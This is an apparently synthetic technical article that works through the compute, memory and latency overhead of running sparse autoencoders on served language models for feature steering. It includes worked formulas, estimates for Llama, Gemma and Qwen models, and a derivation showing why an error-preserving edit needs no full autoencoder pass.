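# The inference cost of running sparse autoencoders on served language models for feature steering

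## How a sparse autoencoder is attached to a served language model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model, as a combination of a few learned directions out of many thousands. Many of those directions match something a person can name, such as a language, a style or a topic. In feature steering, an operator raises or lowers one of the learned directions while the model is writing an answer, which changes the answer without retraining the model or changing its weights. Goodfire, an interpretability company, launched a hosted feature-steering service for Llama models in December 2024 and had deprecated it by February 2026. Steering for live users adds work to a system that engineers have heavily optimized for speed. The time and computing resources this takes depend on how an SAE computes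 its output and how a server runs a model for many people at once.

### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of d numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the connection between layers the residual stream. For each token, the residual stream is a running total of the token's original vector and the output of every layer so far. Each layer takes its input from this total through a linear projection and adds its output back.

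Anything added to the stream at one layer therefore stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it, so a single edit halfway up the model can change the whole answer. The stream also has no preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour, so there is little reason to expect any one of the d numbers to represent something a person would recognise. An SAE supplies a set of directions that are easier to interpret.

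### What the autoencoder computes

In Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, a write-up from September 2024, the SAE takes the residual stream after layer 19 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct as its input x. It then computes two things:

h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

The SAE encoder W_enc is a matrix with m rows and d columns, where m is the SAE's width. Each row produces the value of one latent, a hidden unit of the SAE, and the activation function σ sets most latents to zero. The decoder W_dec has one column of d numbers per latent. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of those columns, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus a constant. Training pushes x̂ towards x while penalising the use of many latents at once. The average number of non-zero latents per token is called L0. x̂ never matches x exactly, and the difference, ε = x − x̂, is called the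 reconstruction error.

Writers often call latents "features", but *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses "latent" for something the SAE learned and "feature" for a concept that the language model is presumed to represent.

Published SAEs are wide and very sparse. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides an SAE for every layer of seven Qwen models. For Qwen3-8B, where d is 4,096, each SAE has 64K latents and an L0 of 50 or 100, so at the lower setting roughly one latent in 1,300 is active on a given token. Some of the team's SAEs for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, have 128K latents with a d of 2,048. The SAEs in Google's Gemma Scope 2 have between 16K and a million latents, with an L0 between 10 and 150.

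In a toy case with d = 3 and m = 5, let x = (3, 4, 2) and let both bias vectors be zero.

| Latent | Row of W_enc | Row times x | ReLU | JumpReLU, θ = 1.5 | TopK, k = 1 | Column of W_dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
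| 5 | (0, −0.5, 0.5) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |

ReLU, the oldest of the three activation functions in the table, replaces negative numbers with zero. Here it leaves three latents active and gives x̂ = (3, 5, 2). Latent 2 is a false positive, and its weak value of 1 causes an error in the second coordinate. Lowering every bias to −1 would remove it but also shrink the correct latents, giving x̂ = (2.4, 3.2, 1). *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses this dilemma to motivate JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero if it falls below a positive threshold θ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. JumpReLU gives (3, 4, 2) here, an exact match that would not occur outside a made-up example. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1 it gives (3, 4, 0), and the reconstruction error is (0, 0, 2).

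*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that TopK gave a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy than the older ReLU at 32,768 latents, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU at least as good as TopK on Gemma 2 9B. Goodfire nevertheless chose ReLU for its 2024 preview because it was concerned that TopK and JumpReLU produce some latents that are active very often. Such latents tend to be harder to interpret, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of the latents in a 131k-latent SAE were active on more than one token in ten.

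The choice of activation function also affects how much a server has to compute. Under TopK, whether a latent stays active depends on the values of all the others, so the server has to compute all m latents to get the value of one. Under ReLU or JumpReLU, it can compute a single latent by multiplying x by one row of W_enc. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI trained an SAE with 512k latents for GPT-4o, using TopK with k = 64. They then replaced TopK with JumpReLU, with one shared threshold that left 64 latents active per token on average, which let them compute latents independently.

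### Exposing latents and steering them

An operator can use an attached SAE to expose latents or to steer the model. Exposing latents means computing some or all of h and reporting to a user or monitoring program which latents are active, without changing the model's answer. Steering means changing the activation so that the answer changes. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an IBM plug-in for the serving engine vLLM, makes the same distinction between "passive programming" and "active programming".

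Tillman and Mossing only exposed latents: they trained classifiers on them to detect harassment and violence in text, and never touched the model's output. A case in Qwen-Scope involves both uses. A Qwen3 model had answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the latents by how strongly they were active on the faulty answer and found a Chinese-language latent near the top. Suppressing that latent during generation removed the Chinese and kept the English answer. The edit itself has a simple form:

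x′ = x + αw

Here w is the latent's column in W_dec, and α sets the strength, with negative values for suppression. In the toy case, raising latent 5 from 0 to 5 adds 5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (0, 3, 4) to the activation, changing it from (3, 4, 2) to (3, 7, 6).

Exposing feature activations needs only rows of the SAE encoder, but the results have to leave the GPU and reach whoever requested them. Steering by a fixed α needs only one decoder column, which has d numbers, and nothing has to leave the GPU. The edit has to happen after one layer finishes and before the next begins, on every token the operator wants to affect.

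### How a server runs the model

A server handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In the generation phase, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. Anwar and Keshvadi (2026) explain in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* why the phases perform differently. Prefill consists of large matrix multiplications that keep the GPU's arithmetic units busy. Each generation step reads all of the model's weights from memory to compute one new token per request, so memory bandwidth limits its speed.

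A standard bound called the roofline model puts numbers on this. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give it as

achievable speed ≤ min(P, B × I)

where P is the chip's peak arithmetic rate, B its memory bandwidth, and I the number of operations per byte read. An NVIDIA H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so arithmetic becomes the limit only above roughly 295 operations per byte. Generating a token for one user needs about one: each weight occupies two bytes and takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Llama 3 8B has 16 GB of weights, and reading them once takes an H100 about 4.8 milliseconds. No increase in arithmetic speed would bring the time per token below that. In the generation phase, then, a few extra multiplications on numbers already at hand cost very little, while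 an extra matrix that the chip has to fetch from memory costs time in proportion to its size.

Servers avoid much of this waste by processing many users' requests together. If 32 requests share a generation step, the server reads the weights once for all 32 tokens. Requests arrive and finish at different times, so modern engines rebuild the batch at every step, which is called continuous batching. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, which covers collecting activations from the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking, describes how tokens from unrelated requests are placed end to end in one long array inside the model. Engines may also split a long prompt into chunks and process each alongside other users' generation steps. Code that edits or records activations must therefore track which rows of the array belong to which request, so that an edit meant for one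 customer doesn't affect another.

GPU memory limits how many requests a server can batch. For each request, the server stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. By Anwar and Keshvadi's figures, Llama-3.1-8B needs 128 KiB of cache per token, or 512 MiB for a prompt of 4,096 tokens. On a 24 GB NVIDIA L4, the weights leave about 8 GB free, enough for at most 15 such prompts if they share no text. Fewer requests fit as conversations grow. Patel and Singh put the cache for one 128K-token context on Llama 3 70B at 42.9 GB.

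When a model is too large for one GPU, engineers split each layer's matrices across several. Each GPU computes a partial result, and these results are then merged. An SAE attached before the merge would read only a partial activation. Goodfire ran Kimi K2 Thinking across eight GPUs and read the residual stream just after the merge at the end of a layer, where the complete vector is available without extra gathering code.

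### Measuring the cost

Engineers measure a server's speed by its latency and throughput. Time to first token is the latency between a request's arrival and the first token of the answer, including any wait in the queue. Time per output token is the average gap between the tokens that follow. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) gives six tokens per second as typical reading speed, so a reader may not notice a small slowdown on a fast server. Throughput is the number of requests or tokens the server completes per second. Users notice the two latencies, while throughput affects what the provider pays to run the service, as *Shift Parallelism* (2025) notes. Peak memory also matters because it limits the number of requests in a batch.

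A small difference in throughput can accompany a large difference in latency. Anwar and Keshvadi compared vLLM with SGLang, another open-source engine, at an offered load of 1.68 requests per second. SGLang completed 1.66 requests per second and vLLM 1.58, a shortfall of 4.4%, but vLLM's median time to first token was 12.3 times as long. vLLM's queue kept growing while requests kept arriving, and their queue model implies that a benchmark half as long would have shown about half the gap. An SAE that reduced throughput by 4% could cause a similar delay on a service already at its limit but barely affect one with spare capacity, so a latency figure for steering is hard to interpret without the load at which it was measured.

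### Where cost can arise

An attached SAE can add computation, take up memory with its weights, disrupt the serving engine, and worsen the model's output.

The SAE's arithmetic grows with the number of latents the server computes, and it matters most in prefill, when the model already keeps the arithmetic units busy. The SAE's weights also take up GPU memory that the KV cache could use, and *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes that memory as tightly budgeted. On the L4 above, each gigabyte of SAE weights would take the space of nearly two of the 15 prompts.

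Disrupting the engine can outweigh both. The easiest way to reach an activation is a hook, a piece of Python code that the model calls after a given layer. Hooks prevent the engine from using optimisations such as CUDA graphs, which replay a recorded sequence of GPU operations without running Python. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) tested a safety policy on a small Qwen model and found that the engine kept only 35 to 49% of its normal throughput when the policy ran through such a hook, against at least 96.4% when the policy was built into the engine. The policy was not an SAE, but the hook causes the slowdown, so an SAE attached the same way would also be affected.

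Attaching an SAE can make the model's output worse, which the timing measures do not show. If the server passes x̂ to the next layer in place of x, the model loses whatever the SAE failed to capture. A strong edit can also push an activation to values that the model rarely or never produces on its own. In its 2024 preview, Goodfire kept each steered latent between plus and minus the largest value it had observed for that latent in its labelling data. The SAE's ReLU encoder cannot produce the negative values in that range.

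## The compute and memory cost of running the whole autoencoder

A full pass through an SAE encodes an activation into all m latents and then decodes them back into an activation. Replacing the model's activation with the SAE's output requires a full pass on every token. Most steering needs much less computation, but the full pass gives an upper limit, and its cost follows from d, m and L0.

### Operations and stored weights

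The SAE encoder has dm weights. Each is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the encoder performs 2dm operations per token. The decoder has the same number of weights. A dense decoder multiplies every column by its latent's value, including the zeros, for another 2dm operations. A sparse decoder uses only the columns whose latents are active, which takes 2d·L0 operations. The biases and the activation function add a few operations per latent, which is negligible when d is in the thousands.

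The SAE stores 2dm weights in either case, because the next token may need different columns.

A language model with N weights performs about 2N operations per token, plus some attention work that grows with the length of the text. A full SAE pass with a dense decoder therefore increases computation by a fraction of 4dm/2N, or 2dm/N. This is also the ratio of the SAE's weights to the model's, so memory increases by the same percentage. A sparse decoder roughly halves the extra computation but leaves the extra memory unchanged.

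For mixture-of-experts models, an SAE adds a different percentage to memory than to arithmetic, because each token uses only some of the stored weights. The Qwen team's SAEs with 128K latents and a d of 2,048 have 537 million weights each. On a model that stores 30 billion weights and uses 3 billion of them per token, such an SAE would add 1.8% to the memory but up to 18% to the arithmetic.

The 2dm figure for the encoder applies when it computes the latents in one step, as standard SAEs do. An iterative search can find latent values that reconstruct the input more accurately. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on synthetic data by keeping a trained ReLU SAE's decoder fixed and searching for the best latent values for each input. With about 3,000 latents, the share of the input's variance that the SAE reproduced rose from 66% to 89%. But each round of the search multiplies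 by the decoder matrix and by its transpose, which takes up to 4dm operations, as many as a full dense pass. Ten rounds could take as many operations as running the whole SAE ten times, so a server that runs the ordinary encoder is faster but has a larger reconstruction error.

### Llama 3.3 70B

Goodfire published the weights of two of its SAEs in January 2025. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* gives an L0 of 121 for the 70B model's SAE, at layer 50, and 91 for the 8B model's SAE, at layer 19. The model card for the 70B SAE gives the same layer and L0 but not the width.

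The SAE's width can be estimated from the size of its checkpoint. The checkpoint in Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* repository is 4.3 GB and stores weights as 32-bit (four-byte) numbers, so it holds about 1.07 billion weights. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a d of 8,192 for the 70B model, and *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) lists the same figure for Llama 3.1 70B. Dividing 1.07 billion by 2d gives a width close to 65,536, which is a power of two and exactly eight times d. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, has a page for latent 65,498 of this SAE, which is consistent with latents numbered from 0 to 65,535.

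With m = 65,536, the costs are as follows.

| Quantity | Formula | Value | Relative to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE encoder, operations per token | 2dm | 1.07 billion | 0.8% |
| Dense SAE decoder, operations per token | 2dm | 1.07 billion | 0.8% |
| Sparse SAE decoder, operations per token | 2d·L0 | 2.0 million | 0.001% |
| Stored weights | 2dm | 1.07 billion | 1.5% |
| Memory at 16 bits per weight | 4dm bytes | 2.1 GB | 1.5% |

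The matrix that Llama 3 70B uses to score its 128,000 possible next tokens has 1.05 billion weights. A full pass through the SAE with a dense decoder takes about as many operations per token as one use of that matrix, and the SAE's weights take up about as much memory.

Llama 3 70B stores keys and values for eight attention heads in each of its 80 layers. Each key or value has 128 numbers of 16 bits each, so the KV cache takes 320 KiB per token, and the SAE's 2.1 GB is equivalent to the cache for about 6,550 tokens. Eight H100s with 80 GB each have about 500 GB left after loading the model, enough to cache 1.5 million tokens at most, and the SAE would take less than half a percent of that memory. Two H100s can also hold the model, but they have only 20 GB left, and the SAE would take more than a tenth of it.

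Prefill also needs some temporary memory. If the server stores the zeros, each token's latents take up 128 KiB at 16 bits before the decoder runs. A chunk of 8,192 prompt tokens then needs 1.07 GB, half as much as the SAE's weights. The server can reduce this by processing the chunk in smaller pieces.

### Splitting the SAE across eight GPUs

When eight H100s share the 140 GB of Llama's weights equally, each reads 17.5 GB per generation step. At 3.35 terabytes per second, that takes 5.2 ms, which would allow at most 191 tokens per second for a single user.

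An engineer can shard the SAE in the same way, giving each GPU 8,192 of the 65,536 latents along with their encoder rows and decoder columns. Each GPU then reads another 0.27 GB, which takes 0.08 ms and lengthens the step by 1.5%. Loading a full copy of the SAE on every GPU is simpler to program, since each GPU already has the complete residual stream after the merge at the end of a layer. But every GPU then reads 2.1 GB in addition to its 17.5 GB share of the model, which lengthens the step by 0.64 ms, or about 12%, and lowers the single user's limit to 171 tokens per second.

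Keeping a full copy of the autoencoder on every GPU also wastes cache memory. The engine usually splits the KV cache across the GPUs, so each one stores only 40 KiB per token, and a 2.1 GB copy on every GPU displaces about 52,000 tokens, compared with 6,550 if the cache weren't split. Putting the only copy on one GPU doesn't help much, because the other seven would wait for it at every step and the GPU with the least free memory would still limit the size of an evenly split cache.

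When the SAE is sharded, each GPU can reconstruct only the part of the activation that comes from its own latents, so the GPUs have to sum their partial results. This adds one merge per token, of 8,192 numbers (16 KB), to the two that the model already performs in each of its 80 layers. Keeping a full copy of the SAE on each GPU would be faster only if this merge took more than half a millisecond. A TopK SAE needs a further exchange, because finding the k largest latents requires comparing values across GPUs.

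The same ratio holds in prefill, where arithmetic limits speed. If all eight GPUs run the full SAE on every prompt token, they do eight times the necessary work, and the 1.5% again becomes 12%.

### Smaller models, wider SAEs and more layers

Llama 3.3 70B is a favourable case because it has many layers. Developers often set m to a fixed multiple of d, called the expansion factor, so the number of weights in the SAE grows with the square of d, as it does in a transformer layer. At an expansion factor of 8, an SAE has about 1.25 times as many weights as one layer of either Llama 3 8B or Llama 3 70B. It therefore adds 3.4% to the weights of the 8B model, which has 32 layers, and 1.5% to those of the 70B model, which has 80.

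*Llama Scope* (2024) provides SAEs for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B in two widths, 32K and 128K. One of its 128K SAEs has as many weights as Goodfire's SAE for the 70B model, because d is half as large and m is twice as large. But it adds 13% to the weights of the 8B model. On the 24 GB L4, it would reduce the number of 4,096-token prompts that fit from 15 to 11.

Google's Gemma Scope 2 includes much wider SAEs for small models. Gemma 3 4B has a hidden size d of 2,560, so an SAE with 262,144 latents has 1.34 billion weights, roughly a third as many as the model. An SAE with a million latents would have more weights than the model. An H100 takes 2.4 ms to read the model's 8 GB of weights and another 0.8 ms to read the 262,144-latent SAE. For a single user, a sparse decoder would save nearly half of that 0.8 ms.

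| Model | Width | SAEs | SAE weights | Size at 16 bits | Relative to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65,536 | 1 | 1.07 billion | 2.1 GB | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65,536 | 80 | 86 billion | 172 GB | 123% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32,768 | 1 | 0.27 billion | 0.5 GB | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 | 1 | 1.07 billion | 2.1 GB | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32,768 | 32 | 8.6 billion | 17 GB | 107% |
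| Gemma 3 4B | 262,144 | 1 | 1.34 billion | 2.7 GB | 34% |

The rows with 80 and 32 SAEs show what happens if an operator attaches one at every layer. The cost is proportional to the number of SAEs, and even at a modest width a complete set outweighs the model. Running all of them with dense decoders would more than double the time per token. (Goodfire released an SAE for only one layer of the 70B model, so the row with 80 is hypothetical.)

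The widest SAEs in *Llama Scope*'s comparison are one for GPT-4, with 16 million latents, and one for Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published d for these models. If d were 8,192, as in Llama 70B, the two SAEs would have about 260 and 560 billion weights, nearly four and eight times as many as Llama itself. Neither would fit alongside Llama on eight H100s at 16 bits. An SAE of that size may be useful for studying a model offline, but running all of it on every user's tokens would take more compute and memory than running the model.

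### Batch size

Batching more requests into a generation step reduces the time the SAE adds per request, but hardly changes that time relative to the model's. With 16-bit weights and B requests in the batch, a GPU performs B operations for every byte of weights it reads, for both the SAE and the model. On an H100, memory bandwidth limits both until B reaches roughly 295. Below that, a sharded SAE on Llama 70B adds about 0.08 ms to each step, whether the batch contains one request or 200.

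The percentage falls somewhat when conversations are long, because the model also has to read a larger KV cache. For 64 requests with 4,096 tokens of context each, the cache is 86 GB and a step reads 226 GB in total, so the SAE adds 1.0% instead of 1.5%. With a full copy on every GPU, it adds 7.6%. In much larger batches, arithmetic becomes the limit and the 2dm/N formula applies again.

The benefit of a sparse decoder depends on batch size. For one token, a sparse decoder reads 121 columns, or 2 MB, while a dense decoder reads 1.07 GB. Using the sparse decoder therefore halves the SAE's total memory traffic, since the encoder still reads all of its own weights. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens, a simple sparse decoder that fetches the columns separately for each token would read 8.1 GB, far more than the entire matrix. In theory, it would still take only 2.4 ms on a single H100, compared with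 4.4 ms for the dense decoder, which has to perform 4.4 trillion operations. The sparse decoder would thus be less than twice as fast despite doing 540 times less arithmetic. Even that speedup assumes it uses the chip's full memory bandwidth, which is hard to achieve with scattered reads.

### Numerical precision

All these percentages assume 16 bits per weight for both the model and the SAE. Operators often compress a model to 8 or 4 bits per weight to save memory and speed up generation. If they leave the SAE at 16 bits, its overhead relative to the model grows. The table shows the size of Goodfire's SAE relative to Llama 3.3 70B at different precisions.

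| | SAE at 32 bits | SAE at 16 bits | SAE at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model at 16 bits | 3.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Model at 8 bits | 6.1% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| Model at 4 bits | 12.3% | 6.1% | 3.1% |

The 32-bit column matters because Goodfire's checkpoint stores its weights at that precision. An operator who loads the file without converting it to 16 bits uses twice as much memory, and the arithmetic may take more than twice as long because GPUs have much faster circuits for 16-bit multiplication. At 8 bits, rounding errors in the encoder could push a weak latent across its threshold, so an operator would need to check that the latents used for steering still respond to the same text.

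### Two measurements

The formulas assume ideal conditions, in which the SAE uses the hardware as efficiently as the model does. Two papers from 2026 report actual measurements.

*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) steered LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, which answers questions about images, towards declining questions it could not answer from the image. The SAE has a d of 4,096 and 32,768 latents, so by the 2dm formula it has 268 million weights, which take up 512 MiB at 16 bits. Measured peak GPU memory rose by about the same amount, from 14.8 to 15.3 GiB.

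The average time for ten multiple-choice questions over five rounds rose from 839 to 847 ms, or 1.0%. The standard deviations were 11 and 12 ms, so the 8 ms difference could easily be due to chance. Hasanov and colleagues also timed the SAE encoder alone, which took 2.1 ms per round, or about 0.25% of the total. These timings exclude the 2.9 seconds it takes to install the hook once per session.

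The method does much less work than a full pass on every token because it runs the encoder only on the last prompt token, to decide how strongly to steer. It then adds a precomputed vector to all the prompt tokens and leaves the generated tokens alone, so the SAE decoder never runs. A dense full pass on every token would add nearly 4% to the model's arithmetic. The 2.1 ms for ten questions allows a check on the bandwidth formula. If the questions ran one at a time, each took 0.21 ms, and reading the encoder's 268 MB in that time requires 1.3 terabytes per second, a plausible speed for a data-centre GPU. The check is only rough because the overhead table gives neither the GPU nor the batch size.

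In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) ran whole SAEs on four diffusion language models. These models start from fully masked or otherwise corrupted text and refine all positions together over many steps. At every step, a hook at each of three or four layers encoded the activations, changed the chosen latents and decoded the result. They generated 20 samples per method, one at a time, on an A10G GPU for MDLM and an A100 for the other three models. They also timed a plain steering vector, added at the same layers through the same kind of hook.

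| Model | Steps | SAE layers | Unsteered | With SAEs | With a plain vector | Added by SAEs per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM, 124M | 1,024 | 3 | 25.66 s | 30.07 s (1.17×) | 25.73 s (1.00×) | 4.3 ms |
| SEDD, 124M | 1,024 | 3 | 21.49 s | 22.55 s (1.05×) | 22.15 s (1.03×) | 1.0 ms |
| DREAM, 7B | 256 | 4 | 7.52 s | 8.41 s (1.12×) | 7.53 s (1.00×) | 3.5 ms |
| LLaDA, 8B | 64 | 4 | 0.83 s | 1.25 s (1.51×) | 0.81 s (0.97×) | 6.6 ms |

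The plain vector cannot really have made LLaDA faster, so differences of about 3% are within the noise. SEDD's 1.05× slowdown is barely outside that range.

The relative size of the SAEs does not predict these slowdowns well. Three SAEs with 12,288 latents each together have 46% as many weights as MDLM or SEDD, but they slowed the two models by only 17% and 5%, respectively. A step took these small models 21 to 25 ms, far longer than their matrix multiplications would need, and Zhou and colleagues explain that in SEDD the procedure for updating the text takes up most of the running time. The formula underestimates the slowdown for LLaDA, which took 51% longer with four SAEs of 16,384 latents each, although they add only 6.7% to the model's weights.

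Zhou and colleagues attribute LLaDA's 51% slowdown to its short steps of about 13 ms, in which the work of four SAEs takes up a larger fraction of the time. This explains only part of the slowdown. DREAM, whose steps take 29 ms, also has SAEs at four layers, and they add 3.5 ms to each step. Adding 3.5 ms to each LLaDA step would slow it down by only 27%. The number of steps doesn't itself affect the percentage, because it multiplies the model's time and the SAEs' time equally.

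The rest comes from the SAEs, which added 6.6 ms per step in LLaDA. Their weights take up 1.07 GB at 16 bits, which an A100 can read in 0.5 to 0.7 ms, depending on the version of the chip. The arithmetic for LLaDA's 64-token sequences should take even less time. So the SAEs ran about ten times slower than the hardware allows. The delay must arise in encoding, changing and decoding the latents, because the plain vector went through the same kind of hook and added almost no time. Weights stored at 32 bits would explain some of the delay, and so would many small GPU operations to change the 20 selected latents one by one. The method's equations also use two reconstructions, one from the original latents and one from the changed latents, so code that follows them exactly would run the decoder twice. The timings don't separate these possible causes.

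A LLaDA step processes 64 tokens together, much like a generation step shared by 64 users of an ordinary chat service, although LLaDA keeps no KV cache. Its SAE ran ten times slower than the hardware allows, so the 1.5% overhead for Llama 3.3 70B is best read as what careful engineering could achieve. If a sharded SAE on eight H100s were also ten times slower, it would add 0.8 ms to a 5.2 ms step, or about 15%.

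## What to do with the reconstruction error

Since x = x̂ + ε, an operator who changes latents edits only the reconstruction x̂. The operator can then discard the reconstruction error ε or add it back, and this choice can affect every answer, including those the operator did not intend to steer.

### Two ways to insert the edit

Let h̃ stand for the latents after the operator has changed some of them. In substitution, the next layer receives only the edited reconstruction:

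x′ = W_dec h̃ + b_dec

If the operator changes nothing, h̃ equals h and the next layer receives x̂, which still differs from x. Substitution therefore alters the activation of every token that passes through the SAE, even without steering.

An error-preserving edit adds the original error back:

x′ = W_dec h̃ + b_dec + ε

Goodfire described adding the error back for its Llama 3 preview in September 2024, noting that this leaves everything the SAE has not captured unaltered. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had used the same method four months earlier in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized production model at the time. At every token position, they split the middle-layer residual stream into reconstruction and error, clamped one latent in the reconstruction, added the unchanged error back, and ran the remaining layers on the sum. Their SAEs explained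 at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the error accounted for up to 35%.

### Why the error cancels

The definition of an error-preserving edit seems to require a full pass through the SAE, because ε is what remains after subtracting the reconstruction. A few lines of algebra show otherwise. The error is

ε = x − x̂ = x − W_dec h − b_dec

Putting this into the formula for the edit gives

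x′ = W_dec h̃ + b_dec + x − W_dec h − b_dec

The two bias terms cancel, and because the SAE decoder is linear, the two matrix products combine:

x′ = x + W_dec(h̃ − h)

The formula no longer contains the error, so the server never has to compute it. Only the latents that the operator changed contribute to h̃ − h. If the operator changes only latent i, whose decoder column is w_i, the edit is x′ = x + (h̃_i − h_i)w_i. Adding a fixed multiple αw_i is the special case in which h_i changes by α on every token.

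If steering changes no features, the formula gives exactly x′ = x, even on real hardware, because it adds zero to x. Code that subtracts x̂ from x and later adds it back can return a slightly different x because of 16-bit rounding.

Following the definition literally is also slower, because it takes one encoder pass and two dense decoder passes, one for h and one for h̃, or 6dm operations per token. For Goodfire's Llama 3.3 70B SAE, that is 3.2 billion operations, compared with 2.1 billion for substitution with a dense decoder. The shorter formula needs only one decoder column per changed latent, so most steering does not require the whole SAE.

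The earlier toy SAE shows the difference. For the activation (3, 4, 2), TopK with k = 1 kept only latent 4 active, with a value of 5, and the reconstruction error was (0, 0, 2).

| Edit | Substitution | Error-preserving edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4, 2) |
| Latent 4 from 5 to 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Latent 5 from 0 to 5 | (3, 7, 4) | (3, 7, 6) |

The short formula gives the last column directly. In the second row, for example, it subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0) from the original activation. In every row, substitution loses the 2 in the third coordinate.

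The cancellation works with any SAE activation function, as long as the operator edits the latents after applying it. It also works for transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of a model's feed-forward (MLP) layer from its input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) steers Qwen-3 models by computing W_dec(z′ − z), where z and z′ are a transcoder's latents before and after the edit, and adding this to the real MLP output.

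Some SAEs need a correction for scale. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes SAEs whose inputs are activations with the mean subtracted and the length then scaled to 1. If s is the length of the mean-subtracted activation, the edit in the model's own units is s·W_dec(h̃ − h), so the server has to compute s for each token. Without this factor, the same clamp would be too weak on tokens with large activations and too strong on tokens with small ones. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues avoided the per-token correction by training on activations divided by one fixed number and then building that number into the SAE's weights.

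### How much substitution harms a model

Researchers measure the harm from reconstruction error by running the model on ordinary text with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activations and no steering. They record the rise in cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

A raw rise in loss is hard to judge, so many papers compare it with the rise caused by setting the activation to zero, and report the percentage of that rise the SAE avoids. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2%. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* warns that this score is misleading, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. For example, if zeroing the stream raised the loss from 2 to 12, an SAE that scored 98.2% would still raise it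 by 0.18, typically lowering the probability of the correct token by about 16%.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* proposes instead measuring the error by the training compute needed to produce an equally good model. With the same SAE substituted at one layer, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A provider serving GPT-4 this way in 2024 would have paid to run the full model plus a very large SAE, while giving users predictions only as good as a much weaker model's.

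For Goodfire's preview there is no comparable number. Goodfire tracked a similar ratio during training, which it called fidelity, but its write-up gives no value. (As printed, its formula also runs the other way, with 0 for a perfect SAE.)

McDougall and colleagues measured how much substituting SAE reconstructions for activations raised Gemma 3's loss on 2,048 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Wider SAEs and those with a higher L0 raised it less. SAEs on the residual stream, where most steering SAEs are attached, raised it consistently more than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, although all three kinds left a similar share of the variance unexplained. This is likely because an error in the stream affects the whole total, while an error in one layer's output affects only one contribution to it.

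As the Gemma result suggests, the size of the reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much substitution harms the model. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) recounts that Wes Gurnee called SAE errors pathological after finding that substituting a reconstruction raised the loss more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Two follow-up studies instead moved the activation along the difference between two real activations, and the gap disappeared. The errors are therefore no worse than other changes in directions the model uses, but the model is much more sensitive to such changes than to random noise. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for transcoders. Closely matching each layer's output sometimes makes the whole model behave like the original, but not always. An operator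 considering substitution would have to measure the loss directly.

An error-preserving edit does not raise loss on unsteered text, however poor the SAE, but steering can still harm the model's performance. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) added the error back when steering Phi-3 Mini. The model still lost accuracy on general benchmarks, which reconstruction error cannot explain.

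### What escapes the operator's control

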